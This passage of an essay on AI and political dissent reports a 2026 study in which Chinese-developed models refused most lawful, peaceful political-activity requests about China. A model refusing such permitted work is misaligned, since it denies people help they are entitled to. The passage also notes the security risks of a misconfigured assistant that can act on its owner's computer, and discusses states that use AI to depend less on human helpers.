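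But open weights don't guarantee a helpful model. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place in each request. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Models | Requests about China | Requests about a foreign democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% |
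| Four developed in the United States | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% |

The Chinese-developed models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the refusals come from the models' weights or from filters on the companies' online services. A dissident who downloads a model avoids the filters but not any refusals that come from the weights. The requests didn't include translating leaks or checking videos, so refusal rates for those tasks could be quite different.

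Open tools are also harder to set up and protect, as Gladstein acknowledges. An earlier issue of the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* gives the example of Clawdbot, a personal assistant that can open files, send emails and install software on its owner's computer. If a dissident configures it badly, an intruder could get into the whole machine. Police who broke in this way would find her contacts, drafts and sources in one searchable place, the same weakness that dissidents hope to exploit in government archives.

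### From AI-assisted states to one without helpers

Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power and would expect a more moderate kind, within the range seen in history. Models have improved since then, but the surveillance systems in use in 2026 still fit her description. In Delhi and Xinjiang, software picks people out and officers question or arrest them. Such a government can find its opponents faster and frighten more people into silence, but it can still be hurt by strikes, by clerks who copy its files and by police who pretend not to hear orders.

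If a government needed almost no human helpers, exposing its abuses would achieve much less. Even if everyone in the country saw and believed a video of a massacre, there would be few soldiers or officials to win over. Crowds could fill the streets without depriving the state of any work it needed. Courts and elections might survive in form. Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections while a small group makes most of the important decisions.

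A country could move a long way in that direction without anyone announcing it, because replacing a clerk or a border guard with software looks like an ordinary cost saving. For most of that time, the ruler would still need engineers to build the systems, officials to buy them and officers to hand over their work. They could all refuse, but they would have less power to do so once the machines were running.
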